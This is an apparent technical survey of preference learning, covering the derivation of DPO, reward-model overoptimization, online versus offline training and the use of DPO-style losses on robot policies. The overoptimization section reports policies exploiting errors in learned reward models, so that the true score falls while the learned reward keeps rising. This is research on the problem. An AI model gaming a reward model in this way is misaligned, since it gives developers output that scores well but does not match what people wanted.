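β ln Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

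The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

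The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), so the last term cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−D)]

D = β ln[ π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ] − β ln[ π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ]

For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. Training requires only the comparisons, the language model and a fixed copy of the starting model. DPO still assigns every answer a score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

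Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 2% and answer B a probability of 4%, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. Before training, π equals π_ref, so D is zero and the predicted preference for A is 50%. With β = 1, a policy that gives A 4% and B 2% fits the labels. A's probability has doubled and B's has halved, so D is ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, and the predicted preference for A is 80%.

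The odds of A against B have to rise by a factor of 4 in this example. With β = 0.1, they would have to rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, to give the same 80% prediction. A smaller β therefore allows much more drift for the same set of choices.

The comparison does not determine the two probabilities. A policy that gives A 0.2% and B 0.1% fits just as well, although the 5.7 percentage points taken from A and B have moved to other answers, which may never have been compared. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty samples new answers and would penalize one that had become much more likely. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons samples no new answers, so it lacks this check.

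As in reward model training, an unexpected label changes the network more than an expected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

### First results with DPO

On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

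In a test with a known reward for writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO for the same amount of drift from the starting model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Errors in a reward model cannot explain that gap, so PPO must have optimized the shared objective less well. The results therefore partly reflect how difficult PPO is to use. The largest models in the study had about 6 billion parameters.

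### When partial return and regret agree

DPO does not depend on whether people judge by summed reward or by regret. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models of preference make identical predictions when the segments start in the same state, they continue to the end of the run, and every action has a predictable outcome. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions because they share a starting state, nothing follows them in the task, and choosing a token always adds exactly that token to the text.

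With predictable outcomes, a segment's regret is the value of its first state, minus its partial return and the value of its last state. The value of the last state is zero because no reward follows a finished answer. The value of the first state is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference:

regret(B) − regret(A) = R(A) − R(B)

If the best possible answer is worth 10 and the two answers are worth 7 and 4, their regrets are 3 and 6. The difference is 3 under either model, so the predicted preference is the same.

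Clips of a moving robot usually start in different states and stop in the middle of a run. Suppose one clip begins with the robot on the floor, where the most reward it can still earn is 50. It gets up as efficiently as possible, earns 5 and ends in a state worth 45, so its regret is 0. In the second clip, the robot starts at full speed in a state worth 100, stumbles, earns 15 and ends on the floor in a state worth 50, so its regret is 35. The second clip is therefore better by partial return but worse by regret.

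Chance breaks the agreement too, as well as the derivation of DPO if we treat a whole robot run as an answer. Suppose a robot can throw a ball in only one way, and half of its throws land in a basket. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β = 1, the formula for π* requires 73% of runs to succeed. No policy can achieve this, because the robot has no other throw to choose and chance decides whether the ball lands in the basket. A language model's token choices fully determine its answer, so in principle it can give each answer whatever probability the formula requires. Contrastive preference learning avoids the problem by applying its formula to single actions instead of whole runs.

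Knox and colleagues object that chatbot developers treat each reply as a complete task, although the conversation will continue. If the reward model measures immediate reward, this ignores later turns, so a useful clarifying question might score badly. If people judge by regret, the reward model instead learns the advantage of each reply, which already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest advantage is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, but only the second justifies considering only the next reply.

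### How text differs from control

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the starting policy as one of the main differences between standard reinforcement learning, which begins with a random policy, and language model training, which begins with a pretrained one. In PEBBLE, a robot had to explore before its clips were worth comparing, but GPT-3 could already write fluent answers. Comparisons could therefore select skills the model already had. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data.

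The drift penalty also depends on a good starting policy. Staying close to GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning preserves its grammar and knowledge, but an untrained robot policy moves at random and has no skills to preserve. The penalty is also harder to apply to continuous actions. Hejna and colleagues found that PPO was very sensitive to the penalty's strength on their simulated robot arms. They suggest that the KL divergence is less stable for continuous actions and that longer tasks make the estimates of future reward noisier.

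Generating new samples from a language model takes only computing time, and the same prompt can be reused as often as needed. A robot has to carry out each run, and someone may have to put the objects back afterwards. In the experiments of Hejna and colleagues, PPO used 3.84 million additional steps. A simulator can produce these quickly, but a real arm taking 20 actions per second would need 53 hours of continuous movement.

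The two settings also differ in how far back the algorithm has to trace a reward to the actions that led to it. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, but InstructGPT's reward model scores it as a whole, and the algorithm doesn't have to predict anything beyond its end. In control, people typically judge clips of one or two seconds, but the policy must maximize reward over a much longer run, so the algorithm has to work out how an action affects rewards long after the clip ends.

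DPO likewise scores the whole answer, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes its division of credit among tokens as implicit. *From r to Q* (2024) derives the method again token by token. Because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, each token has its own implied reward:

β ln[ π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ]

If two answers begin with the same ten words, the terms for those words cancel, so the comparison affects only the words that follow. Two clips of a robot rarely share a stretch of behaviour, which makes it harder to tell which action made one clip better.

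The two answers in a pair also share a prompt, so adding any constant to the rewards of all answers to that prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged too. But adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy for a robot whose runs can end early.

Despite these advantages, language models still require a lot of labelling. In PEBBLE, a simulated robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, while InstructGPT used rankings for 33,000 prompts. InstructGPT's reward model had to judge stories, summaries, factual answers and many other kinds of text, whereas the robot had to learn only one movement.

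### Optimizing a reward model too far

The drift penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already found that models allowed to move further from their starting point earned more reward but produced less natural text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in detail.

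Measuring it with people would have required too many labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these labels and then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

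gold score = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, it peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and falls back to its starting value of zero when the divergence is 148.

They fitted a similar formula for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. They chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it also predicted results for up to 60,000.

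Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its score peaked after almost the same amount of drift.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty limited how much the policy could exploit the reward model but did not make the reward model more reliable.

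Fresh comparisons could correct the reward model as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score. In the example above, splitting a KL divergence of 20 into four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up across rounds, but they tested neither assumption. This reasoning is consistent with the Atari experiments, where agents exploited frozen reward models but did so only temporarily when comparisons continued.

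The gold model always gave the label that matched its own score, so the experiment leaves out mistakes in human judgement.

Over-optimization also occurs in direct methods, which do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

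*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still cites Gao and colleagues' work as its closest empirical predecessor, and notes that they varied the number of comparisons without finding a clear law for its effect. A developer therefore can't yet use their formula to calculate how many comparisons a given amount of training requires.

### Why a separate reward model can still help

Neither the reward model nor the policy's new answers add any information about people's preferences to what the comparisons already contain. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the direct and two-stage methods have the same best solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training is perfect.

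Yet methods that train on new answers usually do better in practice. To find out why, the researchers compared two versions of DPO on Reddit summaries. The offline version trained on the original comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries per post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. Both versions started from the same model and used the same loss and settings.

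With GPT-4o judging the summaries, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever share of the comparisons the researchers used. Both versions used DPO, so PPO's difficulties cannot explain the gap. This also helps reconcile the result with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that DPO beat PPO, because the DPO loss can work well and still benefit from new answers scored by a reward model.

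Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Earlier research had shown that offline methods need comparisons covering a wider range of answers because they cannot control drift as well. This probably contributes, but both versions here used the same form of drift control. More training examples did not explain the gap, since nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online version barely improved the results.

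The one explanation their tests did not rule out is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They illustrate the difference with a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know the right direction at every junction. A model can therefore learn to judge well from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy. Training a policy against that judge then limits the search to policies that are best under some simple reward.

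If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing a summary is as simple as judging one. The researchers first shortened the summaries to two words, and the online version gained only about one percentage point. They then replaced the judge with a score for overlap with a particular human-written summary, and the online version gained nothing. A model would have to know that summary to judge an answer, and could then simply copy it.

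The evidence comes mainly from one kind of task, but the two predictions could easily have failed. If the explanation is right, the advantage should be larger on tasks that need long planning, which would include much of robotics. The earlier comparison of contrastive preference learning with reward models on robot arms does not test this, because both methods used fixed recordings. A fair test would let the reward model score new runs, which would be the main expense on a real robot. A reward model that has learned the wrong cause would also give bad guidance, as happened when a robot moved a spoon past a person's mouth.

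### Comparisons beside checkable answers and AI judges

Some answers need no comparison because a program can check them, for instance by running code against tests or matching the result of a calculation. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI and DeepSeek also trained their reasoning models, o1 and R1, by reinforcement learning on the models' own new answers. The researchers expect a similar argument about judging and writing to apply when the reward comes from a checker.

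Comparisons are more useful for requests with no single right answer. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering.

AI judges can replace people in making these comparisons without changing the loss, as GPT-4o did in the 2026 experiments by Tsai and colleagues. But the choice of judge and prompt can affect which output is preferred. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked only which summary was better, preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. With this prompt, it chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47% of the time, rising to 54% when the prompt also asked for concise writing. People chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

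## Language model losses applied to robot policies

Most of the robots described so far began with an untrained network. Training a vision-language-action model, like fine-tuning a language model, starts from a pretrained one. Developers take a model that already relates images to text and train it to output robot actions by cloning large collections of demonstrations. The resulting policy can attempt many tasks, but the demonstrations contain few mistakes. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloned policy that knocked a part against a peg and kept pushing until time ran out, because no demonstration contained a collision.

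### Actions as tokens

Some of these models output actions the way a language model outputs text. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number in an action into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token, which replaces a rarely used one in the vocabulary. An action for a typical robot arm has seven numbers, for movement, rotation and the gripper, so the model outputs seven tokens per action.

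The probability of an action is the product of its token probabilities. If each of the seven tokens has a probability of 0.8, the action has a probability of 0.8⁷, or 0.21. DPO needs only these probabilities and those from a fixed copy of the starting model, so developers can apply the same loss unchanged to OpenVLA.

### GRAPE: DPO on whole runs

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, trained OpenVLA in repeated rounds of four steps:

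1. The policy attempts each task several times.
2. The algorithm scores every run.
3. For each task, it pairs each of the m best runs with each of the m worst, which gives m² pairs.
4. It trains the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, adding up the log-probabilities of all the actions in a run.

The score requires no human comparisons of runs. It is a weighted sum of three terms: whether the run succeeded, the log-probability the policy assigns to the run, and the quality of each stage. To measure stage quality, a vision-language model divides the task into stages, and a language model writes a cost function for each one. The stage term is exp(−total cost), so a run with stage costs of 0.5 and 1 gets exp(−1.5), or about 0.22.

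In 300 real-robot trials across 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for cloning and 39.3% for DPO on single steps. Most tests involved something new, such as an unfamiliar object or background. On familiar tasks, GRAPE succeeded 67.5% of the time, compared with 45% for cloning.

In simulation, success fell from 43.1% to 34.6% when Zhang and colleagues paired a random successful run with a random failed one instead of using the full score to choose pairs. They could also change the goal by changing the costs. A version trained for safety reduced the collision rate on the real robot from 53% to 30%. But a version trained only to complete tasks reduced it to 39%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the safety costs.

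### One label for hundreds of actions

Two robot runs can start in the same state, but once their actions differ, the robot sees different scenes in each, so comparing the runs no longer shows which action was better in a given state.

A failed run contains many good actions. Suppose a robot spends 90 steps picking up a cup correctly and drops it in the last ten. DPO on whole runs lowers the log-probability of all 100 actions equally. Successful runs with similar grasps raise the log-probability of the good actions, so the errors partly cancel if there are enough runs.

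Long runs weaken the training signal too. A 100-action run contains 700 tokens. If training makes every token in the preferred run 1% more likely and every token in the rejected run 1% less likely, the difference in log-probability between the runs grows by about 14. With β = 0.1, the predicted preference is already 80%, although the probability of each action has changed by only about 7%.

GRAPE's stage costs help to select clearly better and worse runs, but each run still gets a single label. *FlowPRO* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training on pairs of short action sequences called chunks. Both chunks in a pair start from the same state, as two answers share a prompt, and the label covers only a few actions. Such pairs can come from human takeovers or ordinary demonstrations.

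### Pairs that make the robot look

Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that a cloned model's actions sometimes barely depend on the camera image. They distorted the image and measured how much the probabilities of the action tokens changed. The change was larger in successful runs than in failed ones. Their method, VISTA, strengthens this dependence:

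1. A tracking program follows points in a recorded video over the next eight steps. The algorithm draws the paths of 16 moving points on the current image.
2. The recorded chunk that produced this motion becomes the preferred answer. A chunk that belongs to another image in the same training batch becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO trains OpenVLA on these pairs.
4. A second model learns to follow instructions by cloning, using images without the paths. It also learns to match the internal features that the first model computes from the images with paths.

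This requires no new robot runs and no judge. The rejected chunk comes from a competent demonstration and is wrong only for this image. If two chunks in a batch are almost identical, the label is meaningless.

On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks, VISTA raised average success from 76.3% to 79.4%, or 62 more successes in 2,000 runs. On CALVIN, where a robot attempts chains of five tasks, OpenVLA's average rose only from 3.31 completed tasks to 3.34. A version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers improved from 3.87 to 4.02. Chen and colleagues found that cloning on a mixture of ordinary images and images with paths worked less well than DPO followed by cloning, so the rejected chunks probably contributed to the gain.

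### SimPO and the robot's descriptions

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) applies comparisons to what a robot writes about its actions. A language model turns a goal, such as lining up all the blocks, into a smaller instruction, such as moving one block next to another. A second model turns that instruction into movements. The two models train separately, so the written instruction may not match the movement.

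To improve the match, Wulff and colleagues trained a grounding model to score how well a description fits the image and the actions. The system samples several pairs of descriptions and movements, treats the highest-scoring pair as preferred and the lowest-scoring pair as rejected, and updates only the language model.

The update uses SimPO, a loss that needs no reference model and therefore less memory than DPO. It scores an answer y to a prompt x by its average log-probability per token:

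score(y) = (β / number of tokens) × ln π(y | x)

loss = −ln σ( score(preferred) − score(rejected) − γ )

Here σ is the logistic function, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred answer has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −5, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −12. The average log-probabilities per token are −0.5 and −0.6. Multiplying by β = 2 gives scores of −1 and −1.2, which differ by 0.2. This is less than the margin γ = 0.5, and the loss is 0.85. Dividing by length stops the loss from favouring short answers just because they have fewer tokens.

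The method did not improve on cloning. On held-out recordings of a robot pushing blocks, the score for word overlap with human descriptions fell from 0.41 to 0.30, while the score for similarity in meaning hardly changed. The error in the predicted movements also stayed almost the same. The directions of these movements were almost unrelated to the recorded ones, even when the second model received the human instructions, so this test could hardly have revealed a benefit from better descriptions. Wulff and colleagues see the method as a way to avoid costly annotation, but their language model was trained on human descriptions before the comparisons began.

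### Policies without a cheap log-probability

Many newer robot policies produce actions by diffusion or flow matching. They start with random noise and turn it into a chunk of continuous actions over several steps. Different starting noise gives different chunks, so the policy can represent several good solutions, but it does not output the probability of a given chunk. *FlowCPO* (2026) explains that calculating the exact log-probability means solving a differential equation for every example, which takes too much computation during training.

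The usual replacement is the policy's own training error. To train a flow policy on a chunk a, the algorithm mixes a with random noise ε:

mixture = (1 − t) ε + t a

where t is between 0 and 1. The network has to predict the direction from the noise to the chunk, a − ε. Its average squared error, e(a), tends to be low for chunks the policy is likely to produce. Using −e in place of the log-probability turns the difference in DPO's scores into

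D = β [ (e_ref(A) − e(A)) − (e_ref(B) − e(B)) ]

where A is the preferred chunk, B is the rejected one, and e_ref is the error of the starting policy. Suppose both errors start at 1.0, and training changes them to 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. With β = 2, D is 1 and the predicted preference for A is 73%.

D stays the same if the errors rise to 1.1 and 1.6, although the policy has become worse at producing both chunks. *FlowPRO* therefore adds an ordinary cloning loss on the preferred actions. *VL-DPO* (2026) provides evidence for combining the two losses in automated driving. On a metric based on human preferences, training on comparisons alone scored 7.44, imitating the route that people ranked highest scored 7.84, and combining them scored 8.16.

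The training error is only a stand-in for the log-probability. *DEFLECT* (2026) points out that the error corresponds to a bound on the log-probability, and that the gap between the bound and the true value depends on the network's weights. The gap can therefore change during training. Another approach adds random noise to each step of the flow, so that each step has a Gaussian distribution and its probability is easy to calculate. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) uses this approach to train flow policies with PPO.

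In *CrossVLA*, Liu (2026) tested DPO on both kinds of policy, using OpenVLA and a flow policy called π0.5. For each group of LIBERO tasks, Liu made about 200 pairs of chunks by running the cloned policy with increasing amounts of noise. OpenVLA's average success rose from 62.8% to 73.2%, still below its published result of 76.5% for cloning alone. Liu attributes the low 62.8% baseline to the default settings, which pick tokens more randomly. Part of the gain may have come from DPO making the policy less random.

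For π0.5, Liu reports an average of 98.0% after DPO, 1.15 percentage points above the published result for cloning. But when Liu re-ran the cloned policy, it also averaged 98.0% and matched the DPO version in all four groups. The experiment shows that training with the substitute loss doesn't damage a good policy, but it doesn't show that the loss improves one. Liu also compared LoRA and DoRA, two ways of fine-tuning a small number of added weights, and found almost no difference where both had repeated tests.

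### Scoring actions beside a frozen policy

Using a separate scoring network avoids the need for log-probabilities. *JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot policy unchanged and trains a network with about 80,000 parameters to give each proposed action an energy, a single number that is lower for better actions. In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two energies into the probability that one action is better than the other.

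Each comparison is between candidate actions for the same observation. If the researchers have carried out several candidates, the successful ones rank above the failed ones. Otherwise, candidates closer to a demonstrator's action rank higher. The robot then carries out the candidate with the best score, unless that score beats the score of the policy's original choice by too little.

For continuous actions, the network can also adjust the proposal by moving it down the slope of the energy. Suppose the energy of an action a is (a − 0.2)², and the policy proposes 0.6. The slope there is 0.8, so a downhill step of 0.25 times the slope moves the action to 0.4. Ranking actions correctly does not guarantee useful slopes between them, so Wang and colleagues also train the slopes to point towards better actions.

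JevVLA raised success by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on five simulated benchmarks. On CLIPort, a pick-and-place benchmark, it replaced the policy's original choice in 1,316 of 1,800 test runs. This turned 82 failures into successes and 59 successes into failures. With shuffled labels, success was slightly below that of the unmodified policy, so the gain depended on what JevVLA's network had learned from the comparisons. The gains were uneven, and on one benchmark success at opening a faucet fell from 100% to 84%. The network can only choose among the policy's proposals or adjust them slightly, which limits both the possible gain and the computation needed for training.

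### Comparisons against a plain success signal

If a program can detect success, a robot can learn from that signal by reinforcement learning. Two studies compared this approach with DPO, but in both, the preference pairs came from the same signal and so added no information. The studies therefore compare two ways of using a success signal and provide little evidence about human judgement, which can cover qualities that the signal leaves out.

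Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. They trained each method twice, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did better than GRAPE's loss. PPO also did better than GRPO, an algorithm popular for language models, which favours the actions in runs that do better than their group's average. They suggest that the sparse reward made it hard to tell runs apart by quality, and that the fixed set of runs used for DPO no longer resembled the policy's behaviour. They left out GRAPE's stage costs and self-score, so the pairs used for GRAPE's loss were less informative than in the original experiments.

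PPO also outperformed cloning from 16,000 demonstrations. Under training conditions, PPO succeeded 94% of the time and cloning 78%. When the object moved during the task, the rates were 75% for PPO and 29% for cloning. The PPO policy was trained in a simulator, where new runs are easy to generate.

Zhu and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO on four simulated tasks, giving each method the same number of runs. DPO did better when runs were scarce. It can reuse its runs, whereas GRPO discards them after each update. They also trained a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen after each action, and ran GRPO inside it. A second network classified the generated runs as successes or failures.

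| Method | Success with 128 runs | Success with 1,280 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no further training | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| GRPO on the collected runs | 33.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO on the collected runs | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| GRPO in the world model | 47.1% | 57.6% |

With only the collected runs, DPO beat reinforcement learning at both budgets. But when the world model produced as many new runs as GRPO needed, reinforcement learning did much better than DPO. The world model had first trained on a large collection of robot recordings, so this result also depended on that extra data.

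DPO was less reliable when the scene changed. With a new background, it succeeded 34% of the time on one task, compared with 46% for the cloned policy, which suggests that DPO had learned to rely on irrelevant visual details. DPO also stopped improving when Zhu and colleagues repeated the process with new runs, although GRAPE had improved over several rounds. When a real robot had to fit a part onto a peg, the cloned policy succeeded in 16 of 30 trials, DPO in 18 and the world-model method in 21. These differences are too small to rank the methods.
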